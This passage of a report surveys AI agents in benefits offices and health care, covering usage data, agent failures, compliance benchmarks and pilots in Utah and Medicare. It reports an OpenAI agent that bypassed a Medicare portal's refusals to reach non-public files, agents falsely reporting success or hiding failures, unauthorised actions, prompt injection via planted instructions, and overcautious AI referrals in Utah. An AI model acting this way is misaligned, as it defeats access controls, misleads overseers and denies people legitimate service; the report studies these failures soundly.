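*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing models' knowledge of rights. It classifies each scenario by the type of obligation, the people affected, and whether the failure was one of structure, process or outcome. In Dana's case, stopping the payment without notice was a failure of process, and her missing food money was a failure of outcome. If an office tested for the two separately, it would notice an agent that usually reaches the right result but doesn't give anyone a chance to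 reply.

In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, three Google employees (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) tried using rights to judge agents' behaviour. They had two small language models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, assess 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent fails. The models applied two frameworks. One came from the Universal Declaration and core human rights principles, and the other, AIR 2024, compiles safety rules from 8 government policies and 16 corporate guidelines. The researchers also told the models to consider vulnerability, meaning that disadvantaged people need extra protection, and irremediability, meaning how hard a harm is to undo.

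In one scenario, a patent assistant misses an earlier design in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that a surgical suture is patentable. The feedback based on AIR 2024 treated this as a liability problem and recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. The feedback based on the human rights framework identified the risk that a restrictive patent could keep affordable medical technology from the public. It recommended that the agent suggest consulting clinical, toxicological and legal experts, and raise options such as humanitarian licensing.

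Vazquez Llorente and colleagues argue that such feedback could teach agents to consider people other than the user. In the patent example, a judge did consider future patients, which is unsurprising because its instructions told it to look for effects on people's rights. Neither set of feedback, as they describe it, tells the agent to search foreign-language manuals, although failing to do so was its actual mistake. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. They did not train an agent on the feedback, so they cannot show whether it would improve an agent's behaviour. They also do not report how often the two frameworks led to different assessments, or whether human rights lawyers agreed with the judges.

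Conflicts between rights are harder to turn into tests. The annotators for *UDHRBench* found that many answers involved several articles of the Declaration, and they had to choose a primary one for each answer to keep their labels consistent. A benefits office cannot resolve its conflicts that way, because it has to decide what to do. For example, it needs to know claimants' ethnicity to check whether its agent's errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, but data minimisation discourages it from collecting this information. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues propose rules that would stop agents from balancing rights on their own and direct them to sources such as case law instead. The office could settle the conflict over ethnicity data before the agent handles any renewals, by giving the data to a separate team of auditors and denying the agent access to it.

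## How much are agents used in these domains, and how do they fail?

A company that runs an AI model for others can see much of what agents do, because every tool call starts as text that the model writes. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' own software uses to connect to the company's Claude models. It also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow whole sessions.

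Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Anthropic's summary gives no share for health care or social services, although one of the riskier groups of calls involved retrieving patients' medical records. The company also leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform, so if three benefits offices were using Claude to close cases, their work might not appear.

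### Safeguards, people and irreversible actions

About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, looked irreversible. Anthropic describes these figures as reassuring but warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses.

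Claude made these ratings because privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. In manual checks, its ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen with an agent that moderates messages, which handles a lot of text from people who aren't steering it. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, although the ratings could not account for a customer's staff reviewing the work later.

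Irreversible actions still account for about 8,000 calls in the sample. That figure may also miss harm because it is based on the action itself. A change like the one to Dana's status in the invented benefits case could easily be classed as reversible.

Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. That risk score seems low if the money is someone's savings, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It also suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. It uses the scores to compare actions, not as exact measurements.

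A more basic limit is that Anthropic had to judge each API call in isolation, because it can't reliably link a customer's calls into sessions. This could miss a loss like Dana's, which came from a sequence of steps that mostly look harmless on their own. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long jobs. A programming agent that edits a file 200 times counts for far more than a benefits agent that closes a case in six steps, so software's share of calls is not the same as its share of agents. The data come from one provider and cover late 2025 to early 2026.

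### How supervision changes with experience

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can only read files by default and needs the user's explicit approval to edit them or run commands. Users can turn off this approval requirement. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had risen above 40%.

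Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments. Claude also classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

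Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. On the API, however, people were less involved in complex work. Claude classified 87% of calls for the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Most stretches of work are still short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

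These habits may not carry over to a clinic or a benefits office. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works before releasing it, but the only way to check Dana's letter is to redo the income calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in medicine, law and finance may take considerable effort. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong, bears on how well people check this work when software prompts them to approve it.

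Newer usage data are also biased towards programming. An Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Evidence from outside the company is older. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in live use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. It also cites a study by Yang and colleagues, which found that users of Perplexity, an AI search company, mostly used agents for productivity and learning tasks. None of these sources gives a usable estimate of how many patients, borrowers or claimants agents have affected.

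### Common failures

Agents in different workplaces fail in similar ways because they share the same working cycle. The simplest failure is to misread information, as when the benefits agent took a month with three paydays for a normal one. An agent can also misreport what a tool returned. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, group this under "tool hallucination", along with inventing tools that don't exist and entering the wrong details in real ones. Suppose that a hospital's allergy database replies "no record found", and the agent writes "no known allergies" in the patient's notes. Nobody knows whether the patient has allergies, but a doctor who reads the notes will think it is safe to prescribe penicillin. Better models may not fix this, since Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that work to improve models' reasoning has made tool hallucination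 worse.

An early error can then carry into later steps, as it did in Dana's renewal. If a bank's agent records a customer's yearly income as her monthly income, it may then calculate an affordable repayment, choose a loan and draft the offer without making another mistake. Someone who checked only those last three steps would find nothing wrong.

Agents also take actions that nobody authorised. If a finance department asks an agent to find out why a payment to a supplier failed, the agent might send the payment again because it has a tool that seems to serve its goal. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that silently delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. Researchers have begun to test whether agents use more powerful tools than a task needs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) cites one such test, ToolPrivBench.

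Sometimes an agent takes an unauthorised action because a stranger has hidden an instruction in a document it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. This can work because the agent receives its principal's instructions as text, and the emails, web pages and forms it reads are text as well. The agent may still complete its proper task, so the person who assigned it sees nothing unusual. One of the benchmarks in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Prompt injection is a difficult problem for a benefits office because its agent has to read whatever claimants upload.

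False reports of success are especially troublesome for anyone who supervises an agent through its summaries. An agent may report that it has notified a patient about her scan when the message bounced. If the clinic believes the report, nobody will phone her. Such a report can do harm even if it isn't a deliberate lie. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents produce reports that conceal failures, and explanations that do not match what drove their actions.

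The last common failure occurs when agents work together and one doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. For example, an intake agent learns that a claimant is in hospital but leaves this out of its summary. A second agent then closes the case because the claimant has not replied, even though both agents have followed their instructions.

### The arithmetic of repeated steps

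Long tasks give all these failures more chances to occur. As in the calculation for Dana's six-step renewal, if the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right with probability *p* gets all *n* right with probability *pⁿ*. In a 50-step task, an agent that is 99% reliable per step gets every step right about 61% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 95% of the time.

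| Number of steps | All correct at 99% per step | All correct at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts the share of 50-step runs with at least one error from 39% to 5%. Because the chance of an error grows with each step, an agent with an excellent record on short tasks can be unfit for long ones.

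Independence means that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the next. This assumption fails when errors cluster in certain cases. Suppose that an agent never makes a mistake in 90% of cases but gets only 90% of steps right in the remaining 10%, perhaps because those households have irregular wages. Its average is still 99% per step. Over 50 steps, however, about 90% of all cases have no errors, compared with the 61% that the formula predicts. All the flawed cases are in the remaining 10%, where only about one case in 200 has no errors. The formula would underestimate the share of error-free cases for the office as a whole and greatly overestimate it for those households.

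Errors are also not independent when one leads to another. A single misread figure can spoil ten later steps, which makes a flawed run worse. This does not lower the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how often the agent errs when every earlier step is correct. If testers count the spoiled steps as separate failures, they will underestimate how reliable the agent is before its first mistake.

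Finally, a flawed step need not ruin the result, because the agent or a separate check may catch the error. If checks caught and repaired 80% of errors as they occurred, an agent that made errors in 1% of steps would leave only 0.2% of steps uncorrected, and about 90% of its 50-step runs would end without an uncorrected error. That benefit disappears if the check relies on the same mistaken information, such as the payroll total in Dana's case.

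### Testing whether agents follow the rules

An agent can reach the correct result and still fail because it broke a rule. For example, a bank requires staff to confirm a caller's identity before reading out a balance, and an agent that skips this step breaks the rule even if the caller is the customer. Several research groups have tried to build tests that detect such breaches.

τ²-bench, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes it, places an agent in customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The agent receives a written policy, some tools that only read records and others that change them. In some tasks it must refuse a request that the policy forbids, and in the rest it must make the correct change. To pass, it has to leave the database in the right state and satisfy a set of written statements about the episode. The telecoms tasks are harder to sequence, because some of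 the necessary actions are ones that only the customer can carry out.

An agent can pass such a test and still break a rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* uses a later version, τ³-bench, in which agents must get confirmation before making changes and check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or return. The benchmark's checks did not cover every policy that applied, so the researchers had to relabel the runs. Their system can enforce only rules with objective criteria, such as asking before cancelling, and many of the duties of a nurse or social worker have no such criteria.

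A test may also miss changes that nobody requested. For example, an agent that corrects a patient's address but also deletes her emergency contact could pass a test that checks only the address. *CRM-Agent-Bench*, which concerns the software companies use to manage customer records, compares existing benchmarks on whether they catch unwanted side effects and whether they enforce the order of steps.

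*PROBE* (2026) judges compliance on the whole record of a run, including the order of the conversation, the tool calls and the state of the data at each call. Its tester is a trained model that talks to the agent over several turns and adapts its approach to provoke violations. If the tester earns a reward for any violation, it learns to keep triggering the easy ones and leaves rules that apply only in unusual circumstances untested. In a benefits office, those could include the rules that protect a claimant who is in hospital or fleeing a violent partner.

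Writing tests by hand takes a lot of work when an organisation's manual is long. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests from manuals and validates them with formal logic, producing 285 benchmarks in six domains. The method could suit public agencies, which have many manuals. But if a manual gives the wrong method for averaging fortnightly wages, an agent that makes the same mistake will pass a test built from it.

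Of these designs, *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) comes closest to a sensitive domain. It has an agent open bank accounts under ten rules that a program can check. In one scenario, everything is in order and the agent must not escalate the case. In another, it must request documents about the source of a customer's funds. In a third, the customer's name loosely matches one on a sanctions list, and the agent must freeze the account and alert someone. The checker replays each run and applies the rules to the data as they stood at each tool call, because a violation may not show in the final state.

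The benchmark also measures the distance, in handoffs, between the component that finds a crucial fact and the one that must act on it. The distance is zero if the same component finds a sanctions match and freezes the account, and two if the match must pass through an intermediate component. The paper's main result is that dividing an agent's work among components reduces compliance. This matters because suppliers often build products from several specialised agents. However, the benchmark's five scenarios and ten rules are too few to estimate how often a real bank's agents would break its policies.

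A pass rate from any of these tests depends on which rules the test can check. A good score in airline customer service is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a hospital. Hospitals need tests based on their own work, and researchers have started to build such tests for individual sectors. Even those will be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers design agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence in advance.

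### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research public spending on skin disease medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, according to *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), an EFE news agency report published by Infobae. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the model was undergoing internal training and evaluation at the time.

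This agent was looking up statistics for a test in the United States company's own systems. Nobody had given it a health task such as treating patients or paying claims. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, says in a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics that it does not use AI to process claims. The case shows that an agent with an ordinary research question can end up inside a government health system, but it is not evidence about how well agents perform in health care.

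Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers normally use for aggregated figures. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent bypassed the refusals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is a poor basis for estimating how often those models would do the same.

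The portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had read credentials, such as passwords, but Infobae later listed credentials among the things the agent had consulted. The agent also wrote at least one file to the server.

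Opinions also varied on how serious the breach was. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called its impact "relatively minor". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said it seemed a significant escalation from earlier incidents, according to Cyprus Mail. Both can be right, because the data were of little use to anyone who wanted to harm a patient, but an agent that ignores a refusal on a statistics site might also ignore one on a site that holds medical records.

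OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs, but did not contact Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public address for security tips, where staff first saw the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

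ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovering the incident and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded it should have come forward sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has since told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about other incidents.

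Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The public record of agents' failures therefore depends heavily on what developers look for in their own logs and choose to disclose. A hospital or benefits office could have had incidents on its systems that it never heard about.

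## What happens when agents act in health care?

The tasks an agent can do in health care differ widely in their stakes. By late 2026, agents commonly write up consultations for a doctor to read before signing, but agents that change a patient's drugs hardly exist outside research.

### From writing notes to changing treatment

Note-writing software is the furthest along. An "ambient scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record, and Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* lists it among the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine. Many doctors say it cuts their paperwork, though insurers worry that it inflates bills by documenting more diagnoses. Errors in the notes can also harm patients later. If a draft names a drug but omits the dose, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong amount. Letting software write in the permanent record without human review is still a proposal.

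Hospitals also widely use AI for scheduling, but arrangements that involve several organisations are much harder to automate. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ordering a wheelchair, which takes nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of that work undone.

Ordering tests is more serious, because a missed blood test can leave a disease undetected and an unnecessary scan can lead to needless treatment. Clinics use systems that suggest next steps for a clinician to approve. Agents that place the orders themselves work mainly on simulated records. A live programme in the US state of Utah uses AI for prescription renewals, and doctors check its recommendations in the first phase.

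AI also helps to decide whether American insurers will pay for treatment, and a refusal can stop an operation from going ahead. In a pilot run by Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment.

Changing a patient's treatment has the most serious consequences. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues heard about an assistant that helps set up deep brain stimulation, which stimulates a patient's brain through implanted electrodes. The assistant cuts a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician reviews the settings before they take effect. An agent that diagnoses a patient and changes the treatment on its own is still only an idea, and one interviewee doubted anyone would ever want it.

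### Agents sold as autonomous

Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, interviewed 20 people in the United States who build AI for health care, introduce it into hospitals, or use it with patients. The researchers picked people from each group and then asked them to recommend others. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers sorted the transcripts into themes as they went instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand.

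Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, even for paperwork, and one called them "0% autonomous". Companies were nonetheless marketing similar products as able to reason about patients on their own. Participants also disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers meant planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to patients tended to mean a workflow with fixed steps.

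The reasons were partly legal, since clinicians remain responsible for what happens to their patients. But participants also described unreliable systems. One participant had repeatedly asked a system which clinical trials the same patient could join, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none.

Twenty interviews can't show how common any practice is. The participants include many AI researchers but only one nurse practitioner and no patients. People who recommend each other may well share opinions. The interviews ended just as Utah's programme was starting. The study is good evidence that informed people knew of no autonomous clinical agents at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that patients were safe, because interviews can't show how many errors the clinicians caught.

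### Tests on patient records

Researchers have tested agents on copies of hospital software to see what the agents would do without a clinician. The best-known early test, *MedAgentBench* (2025), has 300 tasks written by physicians, such as finding a laboratory result or ordering a drug, and uses the de-identified records of 100 patients. In the first results, the best model completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*.

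Scores have risen since then. *Medmarks* (2026) cites 91% for an older model, GPT-4.1, on a revised version of the test, and 98% once the model had a memory. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for a model built for health care, just above the 93.7% of the best general model in its comparison. Before extra training, the health care model had most trouble writing to the record. It often chose the right action but left out a required field or entered a wrong code, so the server rejected the order.

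These scores overstate the agents' abilities. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. The original test also never carries out an order. It checks that the software can read the request, then reports success to the agent.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 of the tasks five times each with the same inputs to see what this kind of scoring can miss. The less consistent of their two models, at a setting that allows some randomness, placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others, and on 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so the scores did not show that the orders differed.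 Both models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and the researchers don't claim that their rates apply to other models.

Longer tasks are still difficult for much stronger models. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, and the graders check whether the orders exist in the record afterwards. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks. An agent that got 97% of steps right would do about as well, since 0.97 to the 27th power is 0.44.

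GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the figure would have been about 10% (the single-attempt success rate, 0.463, cubed). So the agent does some tasks reliably and nearly always fails others. This is better for a hospital than random failure, provided the hospital can tell beforehand which tasks the agent will fail.

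About half of the failures in *PhysicianBench*, averaged over the models, were in clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at two of the strongest models and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent's answer was mostly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action failed, it was usually because the agent had described the right order in its note but never placed it. A doctor reading such a note would think, for example, that a scan had been booked when it had not.

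*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. In each case, the model had to question a simulated patient, order examinations and record a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases but met all the requirements in only 29.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. Claude asked about most of the necessary topics but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases. The scoring is strict, and a doctor who skipped one required question would also fail the case. But a correct diagnosis reached without the right examinations may be partly luck, and an agent that works this way could treat the next patient for the wrong disease.

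Administrative work isn't easier for agents, though companies have concentrated on it because the stakes seem lower. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on getting approval from an insurer, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and planning care for patients with long-term needs. The agents had a handbook of 1,290 documents and couldn't undo a step once they had submitted it. The best combination of model and software completed 28.0% of the 75 tasks. When agents had to do all the tasks in a single session, the best result was 3.8%, which is relevant to any office that would leave an agent to work through the day's cases.

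*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested similar work on simulated screens, including appeals against refusals and orders for medical equipment. According to Steel.dev, a site that collects such scores, the best agent in the original study finished 36.3% of the 135 tasks, although agents commonly got 70 to 95% of the individual parts right. Anthropic later reported 51.9% for two of its newer models, but it used its own version of the test, and one of those models marked some of the answers. The way an agent sees the screen can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 14.8% to 51.9% when it received a structured description of the page instead of a picture. A hospital therefore can't infer much from a model's score unless it runs the model with the same surrounding software.

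### Automated reviewers that pass hard cases upwards

Since doctors can't check every step, some researchers want other AI systems to do part of the checking. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) proposes a hierarchy of agents like that of a clinic, where a nurse deals with routine problems and refers the rest to a doctor or a specialist. Agents in the lowest tier assess each case first and pass the complex or risky ones to a higher tier. On five health care safety benchmarks, this arrangement did better than single agents and conventional forms of oversight.

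When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the lower tiers were crucial. This makes sense, because a higher tier never sees a case that a lower one has wrongly cleared. If 50 of 1,000 proposed orders are dangerous and the first tier refers 80% of those, the other 10 go through however good the higher tiers are. Adding tiers also does little if they all use the same faulty record or run on models with the same blind spots.

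The study also let doctors give the system feedback, which raised its performance on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, from 40% to 60%. It still got two in five cases wrong, but it did better than the average human. The feedback corrected some of the system's errors without spoiling its correct assessments. This is encouraging for systems that consult doctors, but it gives little reason to replace them, since the improvement came from their feedback.

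An automated reviewer that assesses cases well may still fail to stop a dangerous order. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* uses a suitable test for this, planting errors in an agent's requests and checking whether the reviewers detect them. But the agent proposes its orders in a simulation, so even good results would not show how well the reviewers perform in a working hospital.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

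Utah's programme started around the beginning of 2026 with the company Doctronic. A patient confirms that they are in the state, chooses a drug from their earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions. The AI either recommends a renewal or refers the request to a doctor. It is eventually meant to send renewals straight to a pharmacy.

The AI that renews prescriptions in Utah has a narrow scope. It covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. It may not start a new prescription or change a treatment. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI handles renewals in that class by itself, except for requests it refers elsewhere.

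TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28%, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious.

| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
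| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Referred the request | Agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Referred the request | Found it overcautious | 87 |

If the AI had worked alone, it would have sent pharmacies about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests even though a doctor wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. Many of those renewals may have been harmless. But the doctors judged the cases from information the AI had collected, so if it never asked about a new rash, a doctor could also wrongly agree to the renewal. Doctronic's own figure, a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans, comes from 500 urgent care cases that the company reviewed itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

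The threshold of 250 is also rather low for detecting rare harm. If one in 1,000 renewals in some class were dangerous, there would be about a 78% chance (0.999^250) that 250 renewals included none of them. Even a perfect record over 250 cases would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of dangerous renewals above roughly 1.2%. That is enough to detect a system that is often wrong, but not to establish that a drug with an uncommon fatal interaction is safe to renew without a doctor.

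Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April the board asked for the programme to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. The state's AI office replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation during the first phase. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot to stop. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, worries that a vendor could greatly change the tool once it is in place without facing the same scrutiny again.

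### Is a prescribing agent a medical device?

Medical device law would normally deal with some of this, because it requires makers to show a regulator that a product is safe and to seek approval for important changes. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software, including administrative software such as appointment systems. It also exempted software that advises health professionals, but only if they can review the basis for the advice themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

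An agent that prepares a prescription renewal for a doctor might fit that exception. If the same software sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself, no professional reviews the advice, and the exception no longer seems to fit.

In January the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declined to take a position on the issue in Utah, calling it outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, and notes that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements but can't waive federal law, so the programme depends on the FDA not intervening.

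In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body. One participant told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that only one system based on a language model had been approved there as a medical device, and that it answers questions under a clinician's direct oversight. Approval doesn't prove benefit, because many AI devices reach the market by routes that require no prospective clinical study. The researchers cite evidence that recalls are concentrated among products without clinical validation.

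Systems that review insurance requests would probably fall outside medical device law because their purpose is to decide on payment, but a refusal can still keep a patient from having an operation.

### Prior authorisation in Medicare

Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. Traditional Medicare rarely required this until January 2026, when it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One private company in each state uses AI to review requests for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine and implants that stimulate nerves. Emergency care is exempt, as are treatments that would be substantially risky to delay.

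The official descriptions mention only AI and machine learning, so some of these tools may be closer to scoring systems than to agents. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The company in Texas says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. A clinic can treat a patient without first requesting approval, but the same company then reviews the bill and may recommend against paying it.

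The vendors receive a percentage of the savings when their reviews prevent care that counts as wasteful. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) reports that Medicare will also penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high rates of appeal. Whether the penalties outweigh the reward depends on how many patients challenge a refusal. Many of the patients are old and in pain, and some will give up. In a hypothetical example, a company earns 10% of the cost of each $1,000 injection it wrongly refuses, and patients successfully challenge 5% of these refusals. The company collects $100 in 95 cases out of 100, so the penalty in each of the other five would have to exceed $1,900 to make wrongful refusal unprofitable.

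Medicare does have waste to reduce. Spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, came to $10.3 billion in 2024, or 83% of Medicare's spending on the services the pilot covers. The average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. But spinal injections make up a much larger share of the services than of the spending, so much of the inconvenience falls on people with back problems. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned on arrival that he needed approval.

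Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the AI, because the other states had neither the AI nor the new approval requirement. Human reviewers applying the same rules might have caused the same fall.

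Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the rollout went badly. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months, Medicare had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or plans to correct problems. Medicare cited late responses, technical failures and poor communication with clinics. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, relays an official estimate that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try. The estimate doesn't show how many of the other requests should have been approved.

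In June a House of Representatives committee voted to bar federal funding for the WISeR pilot, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). A committee vote alone doesn't end a programme, and lawyers and medical groups were still debating its effects in November.

### Safety and access

Keeping agents out of health care can also harm patients. Utah's officials point to a shortage of clinicians, especially in rural areas, and refills make up about 80% of prescription activity, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for three weeks may have a stroke while waiting. A fair test compares the agent's results with what happens to patients who wait, as well as with the results of a careful doctor who has plenty of time.

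Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a gap in their treatment while they wait for a doctor. An agent cuts this to 10 but renews a drug for 5 patients who needed a check first. Because it prevents 40 gaps and makes 5 bad renewals, it does more good than harm if a bad renewal is, on average, less than eight times as harmful as a gap. That could be true for a thyroid tablet but not for a drug that can damage the kidneys, which is a good reason to decide separately for each class of drug, as Utah does.

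Access is a much weaker argument for the Medicare pilot. Utah's agent is supposed to remove a delay, whereas WISeR added a step that most of these patients had never faced. Faster AI review could make that step less burdensome, but the benefit to patients has to come mainly from avoiding useless or risky procedures, and nobody has yet measured how often the review prevents them.

### What trials have not answered

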